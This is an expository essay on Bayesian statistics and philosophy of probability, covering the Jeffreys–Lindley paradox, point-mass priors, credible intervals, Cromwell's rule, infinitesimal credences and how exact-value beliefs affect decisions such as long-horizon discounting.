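For the allocator, one such density is 12(w − 1/2)², which is zero at 1/2 and rises to 3 at either end. An even split of 100 items then favours exactly 1/2 by a factor of 276, compared with 8 under the uniform density. But the observer makes worse mistakes about shares close to 1/2. If 5,200 of 10,000 items go to Ann, the uniform density gives a factor of 37 against exactly 1/2. The new density gives a factor of 5 in favour, because it assumes that an allocator which isn't exactly fair is very unlikely to be nearly fair. The observer needs a reason for that assumption other than wanting faster confirmation.

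The slow rate does more harm when an observer tests many exact values at once. *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (2026) looks for sudden shifts in a series of T observations, where nearly every point in time is a candidate. With an ordinary density, the evidence against each spurious shift grows only as √T while the number of candidates grows as T, so the expected number of false detections grows as √T. In that setting, the paper requires a density that vanishes at zero.

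### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

If 5,100 of 10,000 items go to Ann, her share is two standard errors above 1/2. An allocator with w at exactly 1/2 would produce a tally at least that uneven a little under 5 percent of the time. This probability is the p-value, and because it is below the usual threshold of 5 percent, a conventional significance test rejects equal shares. But the Bayes factor for the same tally is about 11 in favour of exactly 1/2, so an observer who started with a jump of 0.5 ends up 92 percent sure that w is exactly 1/2.

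The disagreement grows with more data. If a tally is two standard errors from even, the Bayes factor in favor of an exactly even split is 1.1 after 100 items, 11 after 10,000 and 108 after a million, while the p-value stays at about 5 percent. Jeffreys described the effect in the 1930s, and the statistician Dennis Lindley made it famous in 1957. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) quotes Lindley's version, in which the same data give one statistician 95 percent confidence that a value is wrong and another a 95 percent belief that it is right. The allocator's observer reaches this conflict after about 26,400 items if the jump is 0.5 and Ann's share of the items is 50.6 percent.

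The same tally can count against equal shares in a significance test and for them in a Bayes factor, because a Bayes factor compares the exact value with the average of the alternatives, whereas the significance test doesn't depend on what the alternatives predict. Some alternatives do predict the tally better than w = 1/2. The best of them, w = 0.51, makes 5,100 items about seven times as probable. But only shares between about 0.50 and 0.52 do better than 1/2, and the uniform density gives that range a credence of 0.02. The other 98 percent of the density is on shares that predict the tally worse, most of them far worse.

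In an imaginary warehouse, half the allocators are set to exactly 1/2 and the other half to shares picked uniformly at random. Each hands out 10,000 items. About 1 in 930 of the fair allocators and 1 in 10,000 of the others give Ann exactly 5,100. So 92 percent of the allocators with that tally are exactly fair, regardless of the p-value.

Jeffreys concluded that the threshold for rejecting an exact value should rise with the amount of data. Wagenmakers and Ly (2022), in *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*, report that he repeatedly argued against fixing it at a set number of standard errors. With a credence of 0.5 in the exact value and the rest spread uniformly, the break-even point is 2.0 standard errors after 100 items, 3.0 after 10,000 and 3.7 after a million. Datta and colleagues prove that the square of this threshold grows as the logarithm of the number of items for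 any smooth density that is above zero at the exact value. They also prove that the threshold minimises the average rate of error if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A test with a fixed 5 percent threshold rejects one in twenty exactly fair allocators, however many items they hand out.

The effect also occurs in real data. *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wijayatunga, 2025) discusses a published case with 52,263,471 successes in 104,490,000 two-outcome trials. The success rate is 0.50018, which is 3.6 standard errors from 1/2, and the p-value is about 0.0003. By the allocator's formula, the Bayes factor is about 12 in favour of exactly 1/2.

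Wijayatunga thinks the conflict comes from using an exact value when people mean a small acceptable range. If anything from 0.4995 to 0.5005 counts as one half, the observed rate is inside the range and the conflict disappears. That is right for people who are asking about a range, but it doesn't remove the paradox, which can arise without a jump, as Wagenmakers and Ly also point out. Cousins (2014), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, explains that it is enough for the hypothesis to be much narrower than the measurement error and the alternatives to be spread much more widely than that error.

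### A vague alternative is not neutral

Being vaguer about the alternatives made the observer more confident in the exact value on the log-odds scale, and the same happens on the ordinary scale of shares. Suppose the observer puts a jump of 0.5 at w = 1/2 and spreads the rest evenly over the shares within some distance of 1/2. After 5,100 of 10,000 items have gone to Ann, the results are as follows.

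| Alternatives considered | Bayes factor for w = 1/2 | Credence that w = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.52 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 2.2 | 0.68 |
| 0 to 1 | 11 | 0.92 |

A share must lie between 0 and 1, which limits the effect, but other parts of an objective have no such bounds. For example, the allocator might add a bonus of b points to Ann's score, where b can be any positive or negative number. Suppose a test measures b as 2, with a standard error of 1. Before the test, the observer gives credence 0.5 to b being exactly zero and spreads the rest over a bell curve centred on zero. By a formula in Robert, Marin and Rousseau's *Bayesian Inference* (2010), the credence that b is exactly zero becomes 0.34 if the curve has a standard deviation of 1, 0.58 if it is 10, 0.93 if it is 100 and 0.999 if it is 10,000. As Berger and Delampady warned, this credence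 approaches 1 as the curve widens. Even a measurement five standard errors from zero would raise the credence that b is exactly zero if the standard deviation were above about 270,000.

Cousins recounts that the statistician M. S. Bartlett quickly noticed that Lindley had neglected the length of the interval over which he spread the alternatives. Bartlett said that including it makes the posterior credence "much more arbitrary". This surprises people who are used to estimating quantities, because in estimation enough data will usually outweigh a vague prior. But in a test of an exact value, the interval's length multiplies the Bayes factor however much data arrive.

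Using a flat density over every number doesn't avoid the problem, because such a density has infinite area and its height is therefore arbitrary. If the observer sets the height to 1 in the bonus example, the credence in b = 0 can't exceed 0.285, even if the measurement is exactly zero. If the observer then records the bonus in tenths of a point and again uses a height of 1, the limit drops to 0.038. Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist (2018) point out this dependence on units in *Statistics with improper posteriors*, and say it is a mistake to treat such flat priors as representing ignorance. Robert and colleagues say this dependence amounts to a ban on using them to test exact values.

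Bartlett suggested letting the width of the density shrink as 1/√n, as the standard error does. The statistician David Cox later offered as a reason that people usually test an exact value only when the serious alternatives are close to it. Under this rule, the Bayes factor for an estimate a given number of standard errors from the exact value doesn't depend on n. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) gets the same result from priors built to be indifferent to the sample size. But Cox's reason supports a narrow density only when the alternatives are in fact close, and it doesn't support narrowing the density as the observer collects more data.

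Some conclusions hold for any reasonable width. Taraldsen and colleagues cite a calculation by James Berger for an observer who starts with a credence of 0.5 in the exact value and spreads the rest over the alternatives, using any density that is symmetric about that value and never rises with distance from it. A result with a p-value of 5 percent can't bring the credence in the exact value below 0.29, and one with a p-value of 1 percent can't bring it below 0.10. So a tally two standard errors from even is at most weak evidence against equal shares under any such density, and it can even be evidence for them, depending on the width.

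### Levels with no cut-off

Observers often summarise what they have learned as a range, for instance by giving the value q for which they are 95 percent sure that w is at least q. To find q, they look for the point where the cumulative distribution G equals 0.05. If G has a jump, there may be no such point, because G can jump from below 0.05 to above it.

The observer who started with a jump of 0.5 and saw 5,100 of 10,000 items go to Ann now has credence 0.002 that w is below 1/2 and credence 0.917 that it is at most 1/2. G jumps from 0.002 to 0.917 at 1/2, so no value of q has 5 percent or 50 percent of the credence below it.

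Campbell and Gustafson (2023), in *Defining a credible interval is not always possible with "point-null" priors*, call the stretch that G jumps over the "incredibility interval". They use bell-shaped data and a prior that puts 0.5 on exactly zero and spreads the rest over a bell curve. With 10 observations whose average is 1.645 standard errors above zero, the levels from 0.030 to 0.522 have no cut-off. With 100 observations whose average is 2.054 standard errors above zero, the gap runs from 0.009 to 0.564. A conventional 95 percent confidence interval for those 100 observations starts at 0.040, so it excludes zero. The closest Bayesian intervals to 95 percent are a 99.1 percent interval that includes zero and a 43.6 percent interval that excludes it. If the average stays the same number of standard errors above zero, the gap widens as data accumulate.

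The only way to get exactly 95 percent is to choose the end of the interval at random. With 100 observations, the interval would start at zero with probability 0.926 and just above zero with probability 0.074. Campbell and Gustafson don't seriously recommend this method, which with enough data produces either the single point zero or an empty interval.

A spike with some small width behaves differently. When Campbell and Gustafson replace the jump with a narrow bell curve, every level has a cut-off. As data accumulate, the interval approaches the conventional one, even though the narrow curve remains more probable than the wide one. The difference between a jump and a very narrow density therefore never entirely disappears when credence is summarized as a range.

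None of this makes the posterior defective. As Campbell and Gustafson acknowledge, any quantity with a discrete set of possible values has the same gaps. The roll of a die, for example, has no 5 percent cut-off. Problems arise when a distribution with a jump is reported in a format designed for smooth ones. A common shortcut is to test the exact value and then report a range that assumes it is false. Campbell and Gustafson warn that this makes the observer's stated opinions inconsistent. The observer can avoid this by reporting the two parts separately: a credence of 0.92 that w is exactly 1/2 and, if it isn't, 95 percent credence that it lies between 0.50 and 0.52.

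### Are exact values ever true?

The statistician José Bernardo thinks these difficulties are good reasons to give up jumps altogether. In *Comment* (2009), a reply to a review of Jeffreys's work, he objects to a prior that puts "a lump of probability" on one value. His main complaint is that it leads to the wrong answer whenever the true value differs from the exact one by less than about a standard error, and that nobody can tell when this is happening.

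An observer can become confident that a share is exactly 1/2 when it is only close to 1/2. Suppose Ann's share w is 0.505 and she receives 5,050 of 10,000 items. An observer who started with credence 0.5 that w is exactly 1/2, and spread the rest uniformly over the possible shares, becomes 98 percent sure that w is exactly 1/2. More evidence would correct the mistake, since a million items allocated at the same rate would reduce the Bayes factor for exactly 1/2 to about 10^−19. The mistake is due as much to the uniform density as to the initial credence in 1/2. The density puts only 2 percent of its credence on shares within 0.01 of 1/2, which makes slightly unfair allocators rare. An observer who expects many of them should use a density that puts more credence near 1/2.

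Bernardo proposes measuring how far the data are from the exact value, an approach he credits to Jaynes. He starts with a smooth prior and calculates how much more probable, on a logarithmic scale, he expects the data to be under the true value than under the exact one. For bell-shaped data with a known spread, this is (1 + t²)/2. He would reject the exact value if the result is above, say, log 100, or 4.6. For the allocator, 5,100 of 10,000 items gives 2.5 and 5,200 gives 8.5, so he would keep exactly 1/2 in the first case and reject it in the second, much as an observer with a jump of 0.5 would.

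The two methods disagree in very large samples. On Wijayatunga's hundred million trials, Bernardo's measure is 7.0, a clear rejection of the exact value, while the Bayes factor was 12 in favour of it. Because Bernardo's threshold corresponds to a fixed 2.9 standard errors, his method would also reject about 0.4 percent of exactly fair allocators, however many items they hand out. More importantly, it doesn't give a credence that w is exactly 1/2, though its result is perhaps more useful if only the size of the unfairness matters.

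A broader objection is that exact hypotheses are always false. Cousins has collected statements of this view. Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin wrote that realistic priors in social science "do not have a mass of probability at zero". Stephen Vardeman claimed that competent scientists treat their own theories as "convenient fictions". Joseph Kadane said he had looked for about fifteen years for cases where he might seriously believe an exact hypothesis, and had found one, a test of an astrologer. Wijayatunga quotes John Tukey's similar remark that the effects of any two things always differ in some decimal place.

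Cousins, a particle physicist, replies that such statisticians seem unfamiliar with his colleagues, who often seriously believe that some quantity is exactly zero. His clearest example is the mass of the photon. The Nobel laureate Philip Anderson made the same case about a proposed fifth force. He argued that assuming the force exists and merely measuring its strength gives its absence an infinitesimal prior probability, when it deserves something like 1/2. Arnold Zellner cited E = mc² as an exact hypothesis that nobody should dismiss as unrealistic. Lindley, who named the paradox, still called Jeffreys's method a "triumph" and saw the jump as an honest expression of personal belief. Experiments give the physicists some support. When Cousins wrote, hundreds of searches for effects beyond the standard theory of particles had failed to reject that theory.

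Physics doesn't settle the matter for every exact value, however. Some of the exact values physicists use stand for very small ranges. For example, the standard theory allows protons to decay, but at a rate that includes a factor of about 10^−187, far too small for any experiment to distinguish from zero. Physicists also test exact values that hardly anyone believes. When they searched for single top quarks, they tested the hypothesis that nature never produces them, which contradicted the standard theory. They wanted to establish that the process existed and measure its rate, and a large credence in exactly zero would have misrepresented their opinion.

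So the disagreement comes largely from differences in subject matter. Social scientists mostly study quantities with countless small causes, and no law holds these quantities at zero, whereas fundamental physics has equations that hold some quantities at zero. In 1963, Ward Edwards and his co-authors, who thought that exact hypotheses were usually false, stated a condition that both camps could accept: a test of an exact hypothesis is unlikely to be appropriate unless the hypothesis "deserves special initial credence".

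### Written and learned objectives

An objective that a designer wrote down meets this condition. The number the designer typed has the same role as an equation in physics. It is exact even if the machinery that implements it is noisy, so Jeffreys's mixed prior suits this case.

If the allocator learned its share by adjusting it slightly after each complaint from Ann or Bob, then w resembles the quantities Gelman and Rubin had in mind. Unless the learning process rounds its result, the observer should treat w like the average of the two hundred clerks' leanings, giving it a smooth density and asking how large the unfairness is, as Bernardo recommends.

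Often the observer doesn't know whether the allocator's share was typed in or learned, and the draws are only weak evidence about which. Suppose a learned share would have a bell-shaped density around 1/2 with a standard deviation of 0.01. An even split of 10,000 items then favours a typed 1/2 over a learned share by a factor of only 2.2, compared with 80 over the uniform density. A tally of 5,100 favours the learned share by a factor of about 2.2. It would take an even split of about 16 million items to favour the typed value over the learned share by a factor of 80, so checking the allocator's settings is much quicker.

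## Whether zero credence in an exact value is a defect

An observer who thinks the allocator's share grew out of many small influences has no reason to give any exact share positive credence, so each gets zero. Some philosophers and statisticians consider this irrational whatever the observer knows about the allocator, because they accept regularity, the requirement that only impossibilities get zero credence. For a continuum, that means either measuring credence with something other than ordinary numbers or explaining why a zero does no harm.

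### Cromwell's rule

Lindley named the requirement Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 letter begging the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Under Lindley's version, nobody should assign a credence of 0 or 1 to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. He recommended keeping a little credence, perhaps one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese, because someone who started at 0 would not believe it even if an army of astronauts returned with samples.

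The main argument for the rule is about learning, since ordinary evidence never raises a credence of zero. Easwaran finds three more arguments in the literature. David Lewis wanted to be able to condition on any live possibility, and the usual formula divides by that possibility's credence, which is impossible when that credence is zero. Others think zero, as the lowest possible credence, should be reserved for claims a person is certain are false. Brian Skyrms and others have given the third argument, which is about bets.

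Suppose someone asks the observer with a smooth prior to issue a ticket that pays its holder $100 if w is exactly 1/2. The observer has zero credence in that value, so the ticket's fair price is $0 and the observer should be content to give it away. But the observer could then lose $100 and can't gain anything.

Easwaran replies that the observer can refuse to write the ticket without having a credence above zero. The usual betting argument for the rules of probability shows that anyone who breaks them would accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. It assumes only that people accept bets priced strictly in their favour, not that they accept bets whose expected value is exactly zero. The observer can refuse a bet of the second kind for another reason, such as that the writer of the ticket might lose and can't win. Easwaran also points out that giving the claim a positive credence smaller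 than every positive real number wouldn't produce a fair price, because any positive amount of real money would be too high and zero would be too low.

In the philosopher Timothy Williamson's more lurid version of the argument, someone with a credence of 1 in a claim should be willing to accept a penny in exchange for being tortured if the claim is false. Easwaran objects that this argument would also rule out credences very slightly below 1.

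### When stubbornness is a fault

Easwaran answers the argument about learning by considering what an observer who gives w = 1/2 zero credence would have to learn to believe it. The observer could come to believe it only by learning something else that also had zero credence, such as "w is either 1/2 or 1/3". If people can learn such things, the observer can move from zero to a high credence under a suitable theory of conditional credence. If they can't, because no observation is infinitely precise, then the observer isn't being stubborn in refusing to believe the exact value on other evidence.

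In the allocator's case, the second half of the dilemma overlooks evidence that doesn't require infinite precision. The designer might simply send a message reading "I set the share to exactly one half". Suppose the observer gives a 10 percent chance to such a message arriving and would be 90 percent sure of w = 1/2 after reading it. Their credence in w = 1/2 must then already be at least their credence that the message will arrive and be true, which is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. A smooth prior gives w = 1/2 zero credence, so it misrepresents their opinion.

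Whether a zero is harmful therefore depends on whether any evidence that might realistically turn up would be persuasive. For the office of two hundred clerks, where nobody chose a share, it is hard to think of any. No tally, memo or audit would show that the average of their leanings was exactly 1/2 rather than 0.50000001, so an observer can give exactly 1/2 a credence of zero without being closed-minded.

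Certainties have the same problem. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, points out that someone who updates only by the usual ratio formula can never lose a certainty, even one that an earlier update produced, and so risks staying certain of a claim despite overwhelming evidence against it. The observer with a smooth prior runs this risk because they are certain that w is not exactly 1/2.

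### Infinitesimal credences

Credences that are ordinary numbers can't satisfy Cromwell's rule for w, because at most countably many exact values can have a jump. Easwaran calls a live possibility "minuscule" if its credence has to be below 1/n for every whole number n. His examples include a dart landing exactly on the centre line of a board, and a physical constant, such as the exponent in a law of gravitation, having one precise value. An exponent of 2.00003172 is a better candidate for a minuscule possibility than an exponent of exactly 2, because 2 is the kind of value to which Jeffreys would have given a jump.

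Defenders of regularity therefore turned to infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Wenmackers, in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, traces the idea to well before anyone had a sound theory of such numbers. De Finetti considered infinitesimal probabilities in 1936 but kept to real-valued ones. Shimony saw in 1955 that regularity would require infinitesimal betting odds whenever there were infinitely many possibilities. Carnap drafted about twenty conditions for a suitable number system around 1960, and Easwaran reports that two of them turned out to contradict the rest.

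In the 1960s Abraham Robinson showed that infinitesimals are consistent. His argument starts with every statement of basic algebra that is true of the real numbers. It then adds a new number c and the conditions that c is above 0, below 1/2, below 1/3, below 1/4 and so on. For any finite selection of these conditions, some small real number meets them all. By a theorem of logic called compactness, there must then be a number system in which c meets all the conditions at once. The numbers in such a system, called hyperreals, include infinitesimals and infinitely large numbers, and they obey the same algebra as the reals.

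In 1969 Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg used hyperreals to describe a dart thrown at the line from 0 to 1. In effect, they cut the line into N equal cells, where N is an infinitely large whole number. Any two different real numbers are more than 1/N apart, so they never share a cell. Each exact value can then have the same infinitesimal credence, ε = 1/N, while the probabilities of ordinary ranges change by at most an infinitesimal.

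Applied to the allocator's share, this gives the following credences.

| Claim | Uniform density | With infinitesimals |
|---|---|---|
| w is 3/2 | 0 | 0 |
| w is 1/2 | 0 | ε |
| w is 1/2 or 1/3 | 0 | 2ε |
| w is between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2, to within an infinitesimal |

The pair of values is now twice as credible as the single value, and both are more credible than the impossible share of 3/2. If the observer learns that w is one of the pair, the usual formula gives w = 1/2 a credence of ε/(2ε), or 0.5. The $100 ticket on w = 1/2 is worth 100ε dollars, so the observer has a reason not to give it away.

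In *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2016) develop a general theory of this kind. It combines regularity with what they call perfect additivity, which means that the credence in any collection of possibilities, however large, is the sum of the credences in its members, given a suitable definition of infinite sums. One of their main examples is a fair lottery with a ticket for every whole number. Critics call such a lottery incoherent because no real number added to itself endlessly gives 1. In *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity*, DiBella (2022) shows that a version of this objection that compares probabilities without assigning them numbers would also count against uniform distributions over a continuum. So an observer willing to spread credence evenly over w can't quickly dismiss the lottery.

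But infinitesimals don't solve the problem that the green cheese example was meant to illustrate. An even split of 10,000 items favours w = 1/2 over the uniform density by a factor of about 80. That raises the observer's credence from ε to about 80ε, which is still smaller than any ordinary positive fraction. As Easwaran notes, an infinitesimal credence becomes an ordinary one only if the observer learns something that had infinitesimal credence. The same exception applies to zero credence. To believe the designer's message, the observer needs a credence of at least 0.09, and no evidence could show that ε is closer to that than zero is.

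### An endless run of heads

Williamson argued in 2007 that some possibilities must have probability zero even if probabilities can be infinitesimal. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever. Let All be the event that every toss lands heads, and let Rest be the event that every toss after the first lands heads.

1. All happens exactly when the first toss lands heads and Rest happens. The tosses are independent, so P(All) = 1/2 × P(Rest).
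2. Rest is the same kind of event as All. It is an endless run of heads that happens to start one second later, so P(Rest) = P(All).
3. Therefore P(All) = 1/2 × P(All), and the only number that equals half of itself is zero.

The last step holds for hyperreals as well as reals. The coin case also resembles the allocator's share. If heads stands for 1 and tails for 0, an endless sequence of tosses gives the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, so getting one particular sequence is much like getting one exact value.

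Colin Howson objected to step 2. In the standard model of the tosses, All contains one sequence, heads throughout, and Rest contains two, because the first toss can land either way. If each sequence has probability ε, then Rest has probability 2ε, as a pair of points does. Howson (2019), in *A better way of framing Williamson’s coin-tossing argument*, also considers a version that shifts the whole process of tossing by one place instead of calling the two events alike, and he thinks it fails too.

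*Symmetry arguments against regular probability* (Parker 2018) replies that Howson is talking about the sets in a mathematical model, while Williamson was talking about the physical events. Parker supports step 2 with two assumptions: the laws of physics are the same at all times and places, and the chance of an event depends only on those laws and the local circumstances. If both are true, starting a second later can't change the chance, so a defender of regularity has to give up one of these assumptions. Benci and his colleagues had objected that arguments like this one mix up different models. Parker answers that the premise is about a single model, in which similar events should have the same probability.

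Easwaran draws a different lesson. Imagine a second coin whose tosses begin one second after the first coin's. An endless run of heads on the second coin doesn't seem more or less probable than Rest, or than All. Yet Rest seems more probable than All, since it requires strictly less. No assignment of numbers can fit all these judgments, because numbers always fall in a single order. Using hyperreals therefore requires the observer to make distinctions they have no opinion about.

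Easwaran also shows that trying to calculate the infinitesimal fails. A run of N heads, where N is infinitely large, would include every toss in the ordinary endless sequence, so the probability of All should be at least 1/2^N, a positive infinitesimal. But for any infinitesimal, some infinitely large N makes 1/2^N larger. The probability of All would therefore have to exceed every infinitesimal but be smaller than every positive real number, and no such number exists.

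Another argument uses only one spin of a pointer, so a defender can't blame an infinite sequence of tosses. The rim of a circle is marked at 0 radians, 1 radian, 2 radians and so on forever. A full turn is 2π radians, an irrational number, so no two marks coincide. Rotating all the marks by one radian moves each onto the next and leaves the set without its mark at 0. If the spinner is perfectly symmetrical, the pointer is as likely to stop on a mark in the rotated set as on one in the original set. The two sets differ only by the mark at 0, so that mark must have probability zero. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* (Parker 2012) shows that giving every point a nonzero probability breaks this symmetry even for simple, explicitly constructible sets.

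Parker concedes that nobody has an uncontroversial physical example of a perfectly symmetrical spinner, so a determined defender can say that none is possible. That is a strong conclusion to draw about spinners from a principle about rational belief. It would be easier to accept if infinitesimals let the observer learn an exact value from draws, but they don't.

### Which infinitesimal?

Bernstein and Wattenberg could have used twice as many cells, which would have halved every ε without changing any ordinary probability. The observer's opinions about the allocator don't favour either number of cells. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls infinitesimal probabilities "ineffable" because nobody can say which infinitesimal belongs to a given claim.

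Easwaran turns this complaint into an argument about people's credences. He assumes that a person's credences depend on physical facts, that real numbers can describe those facts, and that the dependence isn't fantastically complicated. But any rule that takes real numbers as input and gives infinitesimals as output is fantastically complicated in a precise sense. The basic axioms of set theory aren't enough to prove that such a rule exists without the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain selections are possible but doesn't specify how to make them. He concludes that nobody has an infinitesimal credence in an ordinary claim, meaning one that doesn't itself mention infinitesimals.

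Someone could reply that physical quantities such as voltages can themselves take hyperreal values. Easwaran answers that people should settle questions of physics on physical grounds, not to rescue regularity. He doesn't object to theorists using hyperreals as a convenient tool, provided they don't take every distinction they can draw with it to be part of someone's opinion.

Li (2025), in *Are nonmeasurable sets significant for epistemology?*, reaches a similar view by a different argument. The paper is mainly about sets of points so irregular that they can't be assigned a length. Mathematicians also need something like the axiom of choice to produce these sets. Nobody could check whether a spinner had landed in such a set, or use the set to make a prediction, so Li thinks a rational person may have no credence at all about whether it did. Li adds that the same points apply to ultrafilters,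 which are usually used to build hyperreals.

Hájek has also compared the debate to an arms race. Real-valued credences can't be positive at every point in a continuum, so defenders of regularity add infinitesimals. A critic can then describe a dart that lands on a hyperreal point, and the defenders need a still richer number system. Giving every nonempty set of possibilities a positive credence takes more numbers than there are possibilities, but a suitable system always exists. The defenders can say that nobody has to choose one number system for all purposes. This is a fair reply to the charge that regularity is impossible, but it makes the size of an infinitesimal credence look even more like a feature of the chosen notation.

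### Taking conditional credence as basic

Another option is to keep the zero credences and treat conditional credence as basic, as Popper did. Hájek (2003) also argues that conditional probability should be the fundamental notion, and that the usual formula, P(H and D)/P(D), is an inadequate analysis of it.

One version gives the observer a sequence of distributions. The first contains the observer's actual credences, and the later ones are held in reserve. Suppose the first is the uniform density, and the second gives 0.99 to w = 1/2 and 0.01 to w = 0.4127. The observer then learns that w is one of those two values. The uniform density gave that zero credence, so the observer moves to the second distribution, which gives 1/2 a credence of 0.99. The sequence fully satisfies the theory only if it is long enough to give every live possibility positive credence in at least one distribution.

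This handles some of the arguments for regularity, because an observer can now condition on exact values and rank claims that have zero credence. For example, "w is 1/2" is more credible than "w is 3/2" because, given that one of them is true, it is certain to be the first. Rescorla also uses Kolmogorov's form of conditioning on events of probability zero to explain how a person can stop being certain of something.

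The ranking is the weaker part. Easwaran suggests comparing two claims by their credences given that at least one is true, or by checking whether one claim's possibilities include all of the other's. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, gives a counterexample to these proposals and to a related one of de Finetti's. All these proposals correctly rank possible claims above impossible ones, but they get other comparisons wrong. Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, proves that if credences are real numbers and claims are ranked in this general way, then two particular orderings of the events in a whole-number lottery can't both be rational. A defender of real-valued credences may well prefer to deny that both orderings are rational.

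Myrvold objects on more practical grounds that people who use these conditional credences rarely say what all of them are, and that the natural choices can conflict. Suppose someone picks a number uniformly between 0 and 1, and we condition on its being a fraction. If equal ranges should still get equal credence, each fraction must get zero. But the fractions can be put in an infinite list, so countable additivity would make their total credence zero when it has to be 1. On Myrvold's view, a statistician with a smooth prior also doesn't need such a credence to say that fifty items out of a hundred has probability 0.0796 "if w is 1/2", because that figure can simply be part of a formula used for averaging.

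For the allocator, taking conditional credence as basic doesn't change what the observer can learn from the draws, because every tally has positive probability. The reserve distribution with 0.99 in it is used only if the observer somehow learns that w is one of two exact values.

Pruss's approach in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems* (2021) fits this situation better. Pruss observes that endless tosses and perfect spinners don't come up in scientific practice. Some cases of the problem do, and he thinks scientists can deal with them by choosing an ordinary probability distribution that preserves "enough" regularity. A mixed prior does this for the allocator by giving positive credence to the shares that someone might have chosen and zero to each of the rest.

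### Payoffs that change gradually

How much regularity an observer needs depends partly on the decision they face. Suppose an insurer promises to pay $1,000 × |w − 1/2|, which grows steadily with the allocator's unfairness. Under the uniform density, w is on average 0.25 away from 1/2, so the expected payment is $250. If the observer instead assigns credence 0.2 to w being exactly 1/2 and spreads the rest uniformly, the expected payment is 0.8 × $250, or $200.

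Replacing the jump with a narrow peak that spreads the same 0.2 evenly between 0.4999 and 0.5001 lowers the credence in exactly 1/2 from 0.2 to zero, but raises the expected payment by only one cent, to $200.01. More generally, if the payoff changes by at most L for each unit of w, moving a jump of size p to values within e of its position changes the expected payoff by at most p × L × e. Here that limit is 0.2 × 1,000 × 0.0001, or two cents.

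So the insurer can safely give the exact value zero credence, as long as it gives enough credence to the values around it. The price based on the uniform density is off by $50 because that density puts hardly any credence near 1/2. Evidence doesn't change this conclusion much, because by the time the draws can distinguish the peak from the jump, w will be known so precisely under either prior that the expected payments differ by only a few cents.

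The ticket on w = 1/2 is different because its payoff drops from $100 to nothing if w differs from 1/2 at all. It is worth $20 to the observer with the jump and nothing to the one with the peak. Such a ticket makes sense only if someone can read the allocator's setting to find out who won.

### A discount rate of exactly zero

A payoff can change gradually and still change too fast for a narrow peak to replace a jump. Suppose a trustee has to invest on behalf of an agent without knowing r, the rate at which the agent discounts future benefits. A benefit T years away counts for e^(−rT) of its value. If the trustee's credence in r is uniform from 0 to 4 percent a year, the expected discount factor is

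(1 − e^(−0.04T))/(0.04T).

After 100,000 years, 0.04T is 4,000 and the exponential term is negligible, so the factor is 1/4,000, or 0.00025. If the trustee instead gives a credence of 0.01 to a rate of exactly zero and spreads the other 0.99 as before, the factor becomes 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.00025, or about 0.0102, which makes the distant benefit about 41 times as valuable.

The last column of the table replaces the jump with a peak, spreading the same one percent evenly over rates from zero to 0.0001 percent a year.

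| Years until the benefit | Uniform density | 1% jump at zero | 1% peak next to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.245 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 | 0.0124 |
| 100,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0102 | 0.0098 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0000025 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 |

The peak works nearly as well as the jump for 100,000 years but is wrong by a factor of ten after ten million. Near zero, the discount factor falls by about T for each unit of r, so the L in the earlier limit grows with the horizon. A narrower peak would work over longer horizons, but no density works for every horizon, because any rate above zero eventually reduces a benefit to almost nothing. An infinitesimal credence in r = 0 wouldn't help, since it would add only an infinitesimal to each entry in the second column.

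The difference can reverse a decision. A project that produces one unit of benefit a year for 100,000 years is worth about 222 units today under the uniform density and about 1,220 with the jump. If it costs 500 units, the trustee should fund it only in the second case.

The size of the jump is very important because, over long periods, the discount factor almost equals the credence in r = 0. A trustee who halves that credence nearly halves the value of the distant future. The trustee therefore needs a reason to assign 0.01, such as knowing that some people hold, as a matter of principle, that the date of a benefit doesn't matter. Without such a reason, neither 0.01 nor zero is a safe default.

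### An agent with an exact target

Zeros cause a different problem for an agent whose goal is an exact result. Suppose an agent receives one unit of reward if a tank of water is at exactly 20 °C at noon, and nothing otherwise. It can choose among several heaters, each of which gives the noon temperature a smooth probability density. Every heater then has zero probability of producing exactly 20 °C, so its expected reward is zero. The expected reward is also zero if the agent leaves the tank unheated at 15 °C. The agent's goal is clear, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer any of these options.

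The agent can restore a ranking in at least three ways. It can count any temperature within 0.1 °C of the target as a success. It can use a graded payoff, such as losing one point for each squared degree of error. Or it can keep the exact goal and use infinitesimal probabilities. If the temperature scale consists of cells of infinitesimal width ε, the probability of the cell at 20 °C is the density there multiplied by ε.

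The table compares four heaters. The first three have bell-shaped errors. The fourth, the erratic heater, is extremely accurate half the time, with a standard deviation of 0.01 °C, and leaves the tank at about 10 °C the other half.

| Heater | Chance of being within 0.1 °C | Average squared error | Infinitesimal chance of exactly 20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine: mean 20, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 4.0ε |
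| Coarse: mean 20, standard deviation 1 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.40ε |
| Hot: mean 22, standard deviation 1 | 0.011 | 5 | 0.054ε |
| Erratic | 0.50 | 50 | 20ε |

All three methods rank the fine heater above the coarse one and the coarse one above the hot one, but they disagree about the erratic heater. It comes second with the tolerance, last with the graded payoff and first with infinitesimals. Each method therefore gives the agent a different objective, and the agent needs to know which one it is supposed to have. If the tank holds fish, the erratic heater is a terrible choice because it often leaves the water at 10 °C, so the graded payoff is closest to what the owner wants.

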